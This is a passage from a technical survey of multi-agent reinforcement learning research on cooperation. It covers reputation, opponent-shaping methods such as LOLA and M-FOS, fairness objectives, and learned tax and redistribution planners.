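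Groups of four imitators and one innovator earned far more in Cleanup and Harvest than groups of selfish learners. In a typical episode of Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to the river and several imitators followed. If it stayed in the orchard, they stayed too and the apples ran out, so the innovator had a selfish reason to clean. When the researchers replaced the imitators with copies of the trained innovator and let learning continue, cleaning and returns quickly fell.

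Copying the innovator's policy without matching its helpfulness worked no better than selfish learning. An agent that copies slowly, over many episodes, responds to free riding too late for the innovator to connect the response with its cause. In the Coin Game, even the full method produced less cooperation than the switching agent, which achieved near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues attribute the difference to the switching agent's clearer responses. In the larger games, four of the five agents had a built-in motive to reciprocate, so the results don't show how few imitators would be enough.

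### Reputation in Cleanup, among people and agents

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, compared learning agents with people. They had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five, for seven episodes under each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour and a display showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked the same and each person saw only their own cleaning record. Groups cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable.

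The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition. Besides the game's reward, each agent received

$$-\alpha\,\max(\bar c - c,\,0) - \beta\,\max(c - \bar c,\,0)$$

where c is the amount the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ the group's average. α was about 2.7 and β about 0.18, so an agent two units below the average lost 5.4 and one two units above it lost 0.36. If nobody cleans, nobody loses anything, so the penalty doesn't rule out universal free riding. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a later account of the same experiment, suggest that it mainly helps agents discover cleaning while they are still learning.

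The agents also cleaned and earned more in the identifiable condition. This is weak evidence that the model explains human behaviour, because the researchers created the anonymous condition by corrupting the record that the penalty depends on. People and agents matched more closely in how they organised the work, which the penalty doesn't specify. Both took turns at the river instead of each looking after a stretch of it, and groups that took turns more consistently earned more. Taking turns also spreads the unpaid work, whereas fixed roles left some cleaners with nothing in other experiments.

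Hughes and colleagues propose that agents learn to take turns cleaning more easily than they learn to divide the river between them. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarcer unless another agent takes over the cleaning, so the others get a reliable signal. Five agents exploring at random would almost never happen to keep to five separate stretches of river.

They also argue that earlier models of cooperation in Cleanup, such as inequity aversion, wouldn't predict the effect of anonymity, because agents in those models don't need to tell each other apart. Nor do agents with the penalty above, which uses only the agent's own cleaning and the average. The anonymous condition removed both the distinct colours and the display of others' contributions, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them people relied on.

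### Records shared among strangers

The same five players stay together throughout an episode of Cleanup. If partners keep changing, an agent can use indirect reciprocity, which means cooperating with a stranger because the stranger has cooperated with others.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating lowers a player's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Suppose the next partner knows the player's last move with probability q and, when it knows, cooperates only if the player cooperated. Cooperating now raises the player's expected later reward by 3γq, which exceeds the immediate loss of 1 if γq > 1/3. With γ = 0.99, partners need to know the player's last move just over a third of the time for cooperation to be worthwhile.

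However, this simple record also penalises agents that refuse to cooperate with defectors. Such a refusal saves 1 but loses 3γq in the next round. Whenever γq is above 1/3, an agent therefore does best to cooperate with everyone, defectors included, and defectors lose nothing. The rule for assigning reputations has to distinguish a justified refusal from free riding. (Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents had another option, since punishing a defector raised their reputation.)

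Researchers call such a rule a social norm. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024), an agent's new reputation depends on its action, its opponent's reputation and the multiplier of a public goods game. The multiplier matters because the deep Q-learners were trained with values from 0.5 to 3.5. When it is below 1, contributing shrinks the group's total, so a norm that always gave contributors a good reputation would reward them for making the group worse off.

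The norm also affects who gets the benefits of cooperation. Suppose all agents follow the same cooperative rule, but the record wrongly lists members of one group as defectors 30% of the time and members of another 10% of the time. If partners always check the record, members of the first group earn 0.6 less per round than members of the second.

### Choosing partners

An agent can also avoid defectors by choosing other partners. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) describes an experiment by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020) in which deep Q-learners saw each candidate's last move before choosing a partner for a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperators chose one another. Defectors also chose agents with cooperative records, but many of those agents retaliated, and after a phase of exploitation and then one of widespread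 mutual defection, the defectors gradually switched to cooperation.

Son and colleagues tested the same idea with 32 agents and varied how many of one another's past moves the agents could see. With only the last move visible, cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds. With the last five or ten moves visible, it reached a similar level but took about twice as long. A longer record helps defectors find unconditional cooperators to exploit, because those agents have almost no defections on their records, while agents that retaliate have some.

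When agents saw only one past move, adding each opponent's identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of games, but it stayed above 50% when they saw five or ten. Son and colleagues' explanation is that a defector needs to learn only how to exploit the one agent it selects, while a popular cooperator has to learn separately to retaliate against each agent that exploits it. Knowing who an opponent is does not help much without knowing how it has behaved. In Cleanup, identifiability came with a record of everyone's contributions and, for the agents, a penalty for falling behind.

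### The shape of the network

Son and colleagues also placed the agents on 300 randomly generated networks, where each played against randomly assigned neighbours and saw only their last move. Mutual defection was more common in networks with more connections. In one family of networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 0.2.

They compare this effect to that of a lower discount factor. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet two retaliators in a row, so it is less likely to learn that defection leads to retaliation. With the payoffs in these experiments, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player yields a higher return than defecting only if the discount factor, γ, is above 0.2. The agents' discount factor was 0.99, but frequent changes of opponent may have had the same effect as lowering it.

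The number of neighbours can't be the whole explanation, because defection also increased in another set of networks, where Son and colleagues rewired links at random but kept the average at four neighbours per agent. Rewiring created shortcuts across the network, and they conclude that defection spreads faster when agents are fewer steps apart. But rewiring also breaks up clusters in which an agent's neighbours are linked to one another, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

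### Cooperators that nobody chooses

Partner choice can divide returns unequally even among cooperators. In the experiments by Son and colleagues, each agent chose one partner per round but could be chosen by many others, and mutual cooperation paid 0.2 per game. A cooperator chosen by five other cooperators would earn 1.2 from six games in a round, while a cooperator that nobody chose would earn 0.2. Son and colleagues found that identity information made the number of games per agent more unequal, but they did not report the inequality of returns.

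A cooperator can end up in the second position by accident. These agents chose at random 5% of the time, so even an agent that had learned to always cooperate defected in 2.5% of its games. A record of one move would show an accidental defection 2.5% of the time, but a record of ten moves would show at least one about 22% of the time.

An unpopular agent in these experiments could still play, because the partner it chose had to accept. If partners could refuse, an agent with a bad record might get no games. It would then earn nothing and have no chance to improve its record by cooperating.

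## Agents that take the learning of others into account

Most of the reciprocating agents described so far follow a rule or motive that their designers supplied. An agent can also learn to reciprocate if its learning rule accounts for how its own policy changes what other agents learn. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the other agents are potential partners. LIO uses the same idea to set the rewards an agent gives to others, whereas the methods below use it only to change how the agent plays.

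### LOLA and the independent gradient

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping with a learning rule called LOLA. Let θ¹ and θ² be the adjustable numbers that determine two agents' policies, and let V¹ and V² be the agents' expected returns. Agent 1 changes its parameters by

$$\begin{aligned}\text{independent learner:}\quad & \delta\,\nabla_1 V^1\\ \text{LOLA:}\quad & \delta\,\nabla_1 V^1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2\end{aligned}$$

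Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to θ¹ and θ², δ is agent 1's step size, and η is the step size it expects agent 2 to use.

The extra term comes from a change in what the agent maximises. An independent learner maximises V¹(θ¹, θ²), its return against the partner's present policy. A LOLA agent maximises V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after the partner's next update. It assumes that the partner is an independent learner, so Δθ² = η∇₂V². For a small update, a first-order expansion gives

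$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + \eta\,(\nabla_2 V^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_2 V^1$$

Differentiating the last product with respect to θ¹ gives two terms, because both of its factors depend on θ¹. Foerster and colleagues drop the term that comes from differentiating ∇₂V¹, to focus on the direction of agent 2's learning. In the other, which is LOLA's extra term, ∇₂V¹ measures how agent 1 would benefit from a change in agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how agent 1 can influence that change.

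### Why the extra term favours retaliation

Take a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Mutual cooperation then pays each player 1 per round and mutual defection pays 0. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability p in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability q_C if agent 2 cooperated in the last round, and with probability q_D if it defected. Ignoring discounting and the first round, their average payoffs are

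$$V^1 = 2p - [\,q_D + (q_C-q_D)\,p\,], \qquad V^2 = 2\,[\,q_D + (q_C-q_D)\,p\,] - p$$

The slope of V² in p is 2(q_C − q_D) − 1, so agent 2 learns to cooperate if agent 1 is more than 50 percentage points likelier to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Agent 1's two probabilities have these slopes:

| | Cooperating after cooperation, q_C | Cooperating after defection, q_D |
|---|---|---|
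| Independent gradient | −p | −(1 − p) |
| LOLA's extra term | +2η(2 − q_C + q_D) | −2η(2 − q_C + q_D) |
| Sum when all probabilities are 0.5 and η = 0.25 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

An independent learner becomes less likely to cooperate, both after agent 2 cooperates and after it defects, and ends up always defecting. LOLA's extra term makes agent 1 more likely to cooperate after agent 2 cooperates and less likely to after it defects, which moves agent 1 towards tit-for-tat. If the game lasted only one round, agent 1 couldn't respond to agent 2's move, so the extra term would be zero and a LOLA agent would learn to defect as an independent learner does.

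### The results of 2017 and later tests

Most of the papers in this section use this Prisoner's Dilemma, although some subtract 2 from every payoff. All returns below are on the scale where mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1.

In 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged a reward of 0.94 per round, while pairs of independent learners averaged 0.02. LOLA agents that estimated the gradients from sampled games learned tit-for-tat 66% of the time and averaged 0.83. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. When they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour, the share was about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from picking up coins regardless of colour.

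Later tests in the Coin Game were less favourable. Tang and colleagues (2026) used LOLA as a baseline and found that its agents only partly stopped taking each other's coins. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier test in which an improved version of LOLA achieved no significant results, even in a simplified game with a fully cooperative reward.

LOLA needs either the partner's parameters or a good model of them. It also uses second derivatives, which are noisy when an agent estimates them from sampled games. Its behaviour also depends on how the agents represent their policies. In the example above, agent 2 updated p directly. If it instead stores a number θ and sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the same step size changes p by only a sixteenth as much at p = 0.5. LOLA's extra term shrinks by the same factor, and the slope in q_C changes from +0.5 to −0.44,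 so agent 1 becomes less likely to answer cooperation with cooperation, even though the game and both policies are the same.

Two LOLA agents also wrongly model each other as independent learners. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape its partner without adapting in return. The error led to large losses in a version of Chicken where both players lose 100 if neither swerves. Each LOLA agent learned to drive straight so that the other would swerve, and Lu and colleagues report that pairs of them averaged −86.

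*LOQA* (2024) summarises several attempts to fix LOLA. SOS combines LOLA with a more stable rule that has convergence guarantees. COLA tries to remove LOLA's false assumption about the partner. POLA, from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), uses a proximal method, which discourages large moves away from the current solution.

### Taking the larger share

An agent that can shape its partner need not offer an equal division. Suppose agent 1 never cooperates after a defection and cooperates 60% of the time after cooperation. Agent 2's slope is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so it still learns to cooperate. Once it always does, the payoffs per round are

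$$V^1 = 2 - 0.6 = 1.4, \qquad V^2 = 2\times 0.6 - 1 = 0.2$$

Agent 1 earns more than it would from mutual cooperation and takes 87.5% of the combined return. Agent 2 earns slightly more than the 0 it would get by defecting, so an independent learner has no reason to stop cooperating. Game theorists call such policies extortion. The combined return has fallen from 2 to 1.6, and equality is 0.625, where the minimum for two agents is 0.5.

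If two agents with this policy meet and neither changes it, they soon stop cooperating, because each reciprocates only 60% of the other's cooperative moves. But each has a reason to cooperate more. An extra cooperative move lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and makes its partner 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round, which raises the agent's expected payoff by 1.2. Two extorting agents can therefore push each other towards full cooperation.

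*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this mechanism to explain LOLA's successes. A LOLA agent models its partner as an independent learner that starts from the partner's current policy. If the agent looks only a few updates ahead, the modelled learner still behaves much like the real LOLA partner, which is itself trying to shape the agent. Over many updates, the modelled learner becomes less like the real partner and easier to exploit. In the paper's experiments, pairs with short look-aheads cooperated, while pairs with long ones tried to extort each other and received low returns. A policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps then extorted a newly initialized independent learner.

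### Shaping over a whole learning run

LOLA usually looks ahead by one update. M-FOS, the method of Lu and colleagues, treats the partner's entire learning run as a single long game:

1. Both agents start with new policies.
2. They play an episode of the ordinary game. The partner then updates its policy by its own learning rule, and M-FOS chooses the policy it will use next.
3. After 100 such rounds of play and updating, M-FOS adjusts the way it chooses policies so as to raise its total return over the run. The process starts again with a new partner.

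M-FOS doesn't need derivatives of the partner's learning rule, but it has to train with many partners that each learn from the beginning, and a real partner can't be reset to that point. In the small games M-FOS also observes the partner's policy, while in the Coin Game it observes only the results of the partner's actions.

The table gives average returns per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The LOLA results come from Foerster and colleagues, and the M-FOS results come from Lu and colleagues.

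| First agent, second agent | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, independent | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA, independent | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA, LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| M-FOS, independent | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS, LOLA (M-FOS trained by a genetic algorithm) | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS, LOLA (M-FOS trained by policy gradient) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| M-FOS, M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When paired with a LOLA agent, an independent learner earns less than its partner but far more than it would with another independent learner. Against M-FOS, it earns less than 0, so it would do better by always defecting, which can't earn less than 0. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until its partner cooperates often enough, then alternates between extortion and defection. The partner keeps adjusting to the last policy it faced, but M-FOS switches before it has adapted.

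The paper's main table reports only the better result from two methods of training M-FOS, and in that result M-FOS exploited LOLA. With the other method the two agents cooperated, so LOLA's vulnerability depends on how its partner is trained.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS earned 44 against an independent learner that lost 25, for a total of about 20. Two M-FOS agents earned about 21 each, or 41 together. M-FOS therefore earned more against the independent learner than against another M-FOS agent, but the combined return was about half as large. The independent learner would have earned about 4 if paired with another independent learner.

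Cooperation between two M-FOS agents depended on the training schedule. The agents trained only with independent learners at first, and the researchers gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) treats training with independent learners and training with other M-FOS agents as separate algorithms. The first commonly leads to exploitation, and the second leads to reciprocity. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) develops a simplified version of M-FOS for larger games.

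### Learning-aware policy gradients

M-FOS uses one policy to choose another. Meulemans and colleagues instead train a single neural network whose memory spans many successive episodes, so it can respond to changes in its partner's behaviour.

Partners usually learn from a batch of B games played in parallel. With 100 games in a batch, one action has only about a hundredth of the influence on the partner's next update, but that update changes the partner's behaviour in all 100 later games. The method, called COALA-PG, therefore gives an action in game b credit for

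$$\frac{1}{B}\left(R_b^{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R_{b'}^{\text{later}}\right)$$

where R_b^now is the agent's reward in the rest of the current episode of game b, and R_b′^later is its reward in all later episodes of game b′. It adds up the resulting gradients over the batch rather than averaging them. Without the correct weights, immediate rewards dominate and the agent misses the benefit of shaping. When the researchers trained the same network with the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting.

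Cooperation also depended on the mix of partners. Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another in groups that included independent learners, but groups with only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. By playing with independent learners, an agent learns that it can move a partner out of defection, and other learning-aware agents then push it from extortion towards cooperation. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium in such a mixed group.

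Learning-aware agents cooperate with each other but still exploit independent learners. Meulemans and colleagues tested this in a two-player version of Cleanup. The independent learners cleaned more than their learning-aware partners, but earned more than they did when paired with agents trained by the rival methods. Pairs of learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less often.

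### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce opponent shaping to a change in how an agent scores its own actions. An action's advantage, A, is the return that follows from it minus the return expected beforehand. An ordinary policy gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

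$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

The sum records whether recent events went better or worse for agent 1 than it expected, A²_t is agent 2's advantage at the current step, and β sets the strength of the effect. The sum and A²_t can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases:

| Recent events for agent 1 | Action helps agent 2 | Action hurts agent 2 |
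|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | more likely | less likely |
| Worse than expected | less likely | more likely |

If agent 2 unexpectedly defects, agent 1's recent advantages become negative, and the extra term makes agent 1 less likely to take actions that help agent 2. The trained policies closely resembled tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and constant defectors could not exploit them.

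Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the policies, LOLA's extra term contains a similar product of advantages. Their own method requires no imagined updates, but agent 1 still has to estimate agent 2's advantages, and the algorithm uses agent 2's rewards to do this.

They also prove that the extra term is zero at any equilibrium. This removes one of the faults that *COLA* reports in LOLA, namely that LOLA can push agents away from points where they would otherwise stay. But constant mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so the extra term does not push agents that have settled there to leave.

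### Inferring a partner during the game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) obtained cooperation without a shaping term. Its agents are neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In training, each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy whose probabilities of cooperating after each outcome are chosen at random. Agents aren't told which kind of partner they have, so they must work it out during the game and adapt.

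This variety doesn't directly teach agents to cooperate. In the simplified model above, q_C exceeds q_D by more than 0.5 in only one of eight randomly chosen policies, so the best response is usually to defect. It does teach them to look for partners that reward cooperation. Weis and colleagues then trace how this leads to cooperation:

1. An agent trained only against the random policies learned to find a good response to its partner within a single game.
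2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by making cooperation the better response.
3. When two extorting agents trained together, each drew more cooperation from the other, first within games and then from one training update to the next.

With the full mix of partners, agents cooperated under both training methods tested. One was an ordinary policy gradient method, and the other used a network to predict how the game would continue and favoured actions with better predicted outcomes. Without the random partners, or when told whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting. An agent that already knows its partner's policy has little to learn during the game, so its partner has little opportunity to shape its behaviour.

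Extortion sometimes earned less than mutual cooperation. In the second step, the agents trained with the prediction method earned about 0.9 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation, although they still got the larger share. Those trained with the policy gradient earned about 1.25. In the third step, some pairs trained with the policy gradient moved towards cooperation but later returned to mutual defection.

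All these experiments used a two-player game where each agent has only two actions. An agent in Cleanup would have to infer several partners' policies at once while also learning to clean and collect apples.

### Shaping more than one partner

Advantage Alignment has a version for larger groups, in which agent i adds up the advantages of all the others:

$$A^i_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^i_k\right)\sum_{j\neq i}A^j_t$$

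The first sum doesn't show who caused agent i's losses. If one member of a group starts to free ride, the extra term discourages agent i from helping any of the others, including those that still contribute. Withholding contributions in a public goods game has a similar problem.

Duque and colleagues nevertheless report that their method outperforms earlier ones in Melting Pot's open version of Harvest, which has seven agents in its standard form. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the method to train language models.

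Tang and colleagues included LOLA as a baseline in a foraging game with 12 agents, but their punishment method outperformed it. The largest group in which a shaping method clearly succeeded appears to be eight agents, though a study with more may exist. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a climate simulation that by default has five companies and three investors. Companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. The result depends on a modified game, because the simulation was barely a social dilemma with its original settings. The researchers therefore made mitigation spending 70 times as effective.

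In the modified game, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than ordinary policy gradient agents, including those whose investors received extra reward for backing climate-friendly companies. It also kept climate risk equally low with less spending on mitigation. The study's main measures are total wealth, total mitigation and climate risk, which don't show how the companies and investors divided the gains.

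## Training for fairness and planners that redistribute

Total wealth can grow while most of it goes to a few agents, so a designer who cares about the division has to include it in the objective. Economists call a formula that turns everyone's returns into a single score for the group a social welfare function. Four common choices are:

- the total return;
- the return of the worst-off agent;
- Nash welfare, here the plain product of the returns;
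- the generalised Gini function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones larger weights.

For three agents, the last of these is

$$G = w_1u_{(1)} + w_2u_{(2)} + w_3u_{(3)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > w_3$$

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest return and u₍₃₎ the highest. The table uses weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Division | Total | Worst-off | Nash welfare | Generalised Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
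| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 10 | 1,000 | 8.75 |
| 30, 5, 1 | 36 | 1 | 150 | 5.5 |
| 12, 12, 8 | 32 | 8 | 1,152 | 8.5 |

The total is highest for (30, 5, 1), Nash welfare is highest for (12, 12, 8), and the other two are highest for the equal division, (10, 10, 10). Moving from the equal division to (12, 12, 8) takes 2 from one agent and gives 2 to each of the others. The generalised Gini function therefore ranks the equal division highest only if w₁ is larger than w₂ + w₃. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, it would rank (12, 12, 8) highest.

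Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require three properties of a fair objective. It must not depend on which agent gets which return, it must improve when a richer agent gives part of its lead to a poorer one, and it must improve when somebody gains and nobody loses. The total return fails the second. The worst-off agent's return fails the third, since (10, 10, 10) and (10, 50, 50) both score 10. The generalised Gini function meets all three, and so does Nash welfare, the product of the returns, if every return is positive. With negative returns the product is meaningless; for example, (−50, −50, 10) scores 25,000.

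The objective also determines how much a learner gains by helping each agent. When the returns are (30, 5, 1), an extra unit for the poorest agent raises the generalised Gini score four times as much as an extra unit for the richest, and raises the logarithm of Nash welfare 30 times as much.

### A controller that switches between earning and holding back

An agent can't easily learn both to earn and to share, because the right action depends on how much the others have. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the problem between several networks inside each agent. One of them, the controller, learns from a "fair-efficient" reward:

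$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u/c}{\varepsilon + |u_i/\bar u - 1|}$$

Here u_i is agent i's average reward per step so far, ū is the group's average, c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step, and ε is 0.1. The numerator rewards a productive group, and the denominator penalises an agent for being above or below the average.

Suppose four agents share a machine that gives its user a reward of 1 per step. If they use it equally and never leave it idle, their average reward per step, ū, is 0.25 and each gets a fair-efficient reward of 2.5. If one agent uses the machine all the time, its fair-efficient reward is 0.08 and the others each get 0.23. An agent that is 10% above or below the average loses half its fair-efficient reward, the same loss it would have if the group shared the machine equally but left it idle half the time.

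The controller never acts in the game directly. Every 25 or 50 steps it chooses one of four other networks to act:

1. The first network learns to maximise the ordinary reward.
2. The other three learn to behave in varied ways that the controller can tell apart.
3. The controller learns when to use each one. It tends to choose the first when the agent is below average and one of the others when it is above.

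In a large group, agents can estimate the average by repeatedly exchanging estimates with their neighbours, and this worked about as well as giving them the true average.

The researchers tested the method in three games. In the first, four agents shared one resource. In the second, ten agents chased targets, and an agent became larger and faster with each target it caught. In the third, five agents collected gems to make different parts, and each finished product needed one part from every agent. The researchers measured inequality by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the agents' earnings divided by their mean.

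| Game and method | Group result | Inequality | Lowest and highest earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource, independent | 96% use | 1.57 | 0 and 0.88 |
| Shared resource, inequity-averse | 72% use | 0.69 | 0.04 and 0.35 |
| Shared resource, controller | 90% use | 0.17 | 0.18 and 0.28 |
| Growing agents, independent | 791 catches | 0.86 | 1 and 202 |
| Growing agents, inequity-averse | 702 catches | 0.80 | 2 and 152 |
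| Growing agents, controller | 830 catches | 0.06 | 79 and 94 |
| Factory, independent | 19 products | 0.38 | 19 and 58 parts |
| Factory, inequity-averse | 19 products | 0.27 | 19 and 42 parts |
| Factory, controller | 48 products | 0.10 | 48 and 63 parts |

Fairness reduced the total only in the first game, where agents lose time when they swap places. The loss of six percentage points was smaller than the variation between runs of the independent learners.

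The rules of the other two games explain why fairness helped. According to the growth rates in the paper's appendix, an agent reaches its maximum size and speed after at most 28 catches. A fair group therefore has ten fully grown agents for most of the episode, while an unequal group has some that never grow. In the factory, the number of products equals the output of the least productive agent, so any imbalance wastes parts.

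The comparison with inequity aversion is less informative, because Jiang and Lu used settings that Hughes and colleagues chose for other games. But the division into several networks clearly mattered. A single network trained on the same fair-efficient reward used the shared resource only 57% of the time and made 15 products.

These results provide little evidence about a commons that agents can destroy. The fair-efficient reward was designed for resources that selfish agents already use almost fully, as they did in the first game. In Harvest, its penalty for unequal earnings would probably help as little as guilt did, so only the numerator would discourage overharvesting.

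### Separate networks for oneself and the team

Zimmer and colleagues object that this method assumes equal access to resources among agents, and that a low coefficient of variation does not guarantee a productive group. They train agents directly on a welfare function. They also distinguish agents from users, because when the agents are traffic lights, it is the drivers who benefit from short queues.

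Each agent has two networks. The self-oriented network learns to raise the return of the agent's own users. The team-oriented network takes as input the first network's action probabilities and the estimated returns of the agent's neighbours, and learns to raise the group's welfare. Its training signal is a sum of all the agents' advantages, weighted according to the welfare function. If three agents had returns of 30, 5 and 1, for instance, the generalised Gini function would multiply their advantages by 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, respectively.

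At the start of training, agents always act on the self-oriented network. The probability of using it then falls steadily and reaches zero halfway through training. Agents therefore learn to earn reward before they learn when to give way to others, and noisy signals from other agents don't interfere with that early learning.

In the game with growing agents, the version with the generalised Gini function outperformed Jiang and Lu's controller in total catches and equality. A version with an objective close to Nash welfare gave the poorest agent more than the controller did, but had a higher coefficient of variation.

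The researchers also tested a simulated grid of nine intersections, where traffic is naturally heavier at some than at others. Independent learners caused longer total waits than a fixed timetable, while agents trained on the generalised Gini function had the shortest waits. The controller method made waits more equal than random switching did, but had the longest total wait. The researchers could not use the objective close to Nash welfare here, because waiting times count as negative rewards.

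Fairness did not reduce total return in this test because selfish control was inefficient as well as unequal, but it can in other settings. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, found that the trade-off between fairness and total return depends on how skilled the agents are. Their method requires that if two agents swap situations, they also swap behaviour, which prevents the team from permanently assigning one agent the worse role. A softer version, which penalises departures from this rule instead of forbidding them, achieved higher returns than the strict version and fairer outcomes than unconstrained training.

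### A planner that sets taxes

Agents that care only about their own returns have no reason to adopt a welfare objective. A planner outside the group can change their incentives, for instance by taxing and redistributing what they earn. Suppose a planner taxes net earnings in the five-player public goods game at a flat 50% and divides the revenue equally among the players. Each player then keeps 60% of its own earnings, counting its share of the revenue. A 50% tax is the lowest at which free riding no longer earns a player more than contributing. The transfers are the same as in reward exchange, but the players don't have to agree to them.

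In an ordinary economy, a tax can also weaken the incentive to work. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in a simulation where four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. The agents differ in how much they earn from each house. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps, and at the start of each year a planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket. It then divides the revenue equally among the agents.

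Both sides learn. Each agent maximises a utility that rises with its coins, at a decreasing rate, and falls with its labour. The planner maximises social welfare, either the product of equality and productivity or an average of utilities that gives more weight to agents with low incomes. (With the equality measure defined earlier, the product of equality and total income is itself a generalised Gini function. For three agents its weights are 5/3, 1 and 1/3, so it favours the equal division in the first table.)

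This kind of training is unstable because every change in the tax rates changes what the agents should do, and every change in their behaviour changes which rates are best. An agent that pays heavy taxes before it knows how to earn may also stop exploring. Zheng and colleagues therefore train in stages:

1. They introduce the cost of labour gradually, and then taxes.
2. The agents learn to respond to a wide range of random tax rates.
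3. The planner begins to learn, and both sides keep exploring while they adapt to each other.

In a one-step economy with 100 agents, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as those set by economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula, which is optimal in that setting. In the building economy with four agents, the product of equality and productivity was 12% higher under the planner's taxes than under the Saez tax, and the weighted utility was 8% higher. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%.

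The earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), compared an economy taxed by the planner with one without taxes. With the planner, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower, so the product of the two was about 31% higher. A designer who valued only total output would choose no taxes.

The Saez formula did worse in the building economy because it assumes that agents don't affect one another. When the planner taxed the best builder more heavily, that agent bought fewer materials. Prices and trade fell, and the poorest agents, who sold the materials, earned less. The comparison was fair to the formula, since the researchers tried many values for its main parameter and used the best one.

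The agents also learned to avoid tax. The planner's learned rates were highest for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower for the brackets on either side. In a simplified version with a rate of 50% in that range and 10% elsewhere, an agent that earns 160 in each of two years pays about 129 in total. An agent that earns 39 in one year and 281 in the next pays about 80 on the same total income. High earners learned to shift income between years under the planner's tax, but not under a tax modelled on the US federal system, whose rates rise with income. The planner's tax still produced higher welfare than the other taxes, because the planner had learned alongside agents that avoided tax.

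*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax policies depends on the chosen welfare function and on which responses to taxation the simulation leaves out. The simulated agents can't emigrate or hide income, for example, and they are all trained to maximise their own utility. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not ready for use in real policy.

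### A redistribution rule chosen by vote

People may not behave like trained agents, and they may prefer a different welfare function from the researcher's. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems by training a planner to win votes. Four people played ten rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. One player received 10 coins per round, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. A redistribution rule determined each player's share of the common fund.

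The table shows three rules the researchers designed themselves and the payouts under each when players with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins contribute all their coins.

| Rule | Basis of payout | Richer player's payout | Each poorer player's payout | Richer player's contributions over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equal shares | 6.4 | 6.4 | fell |
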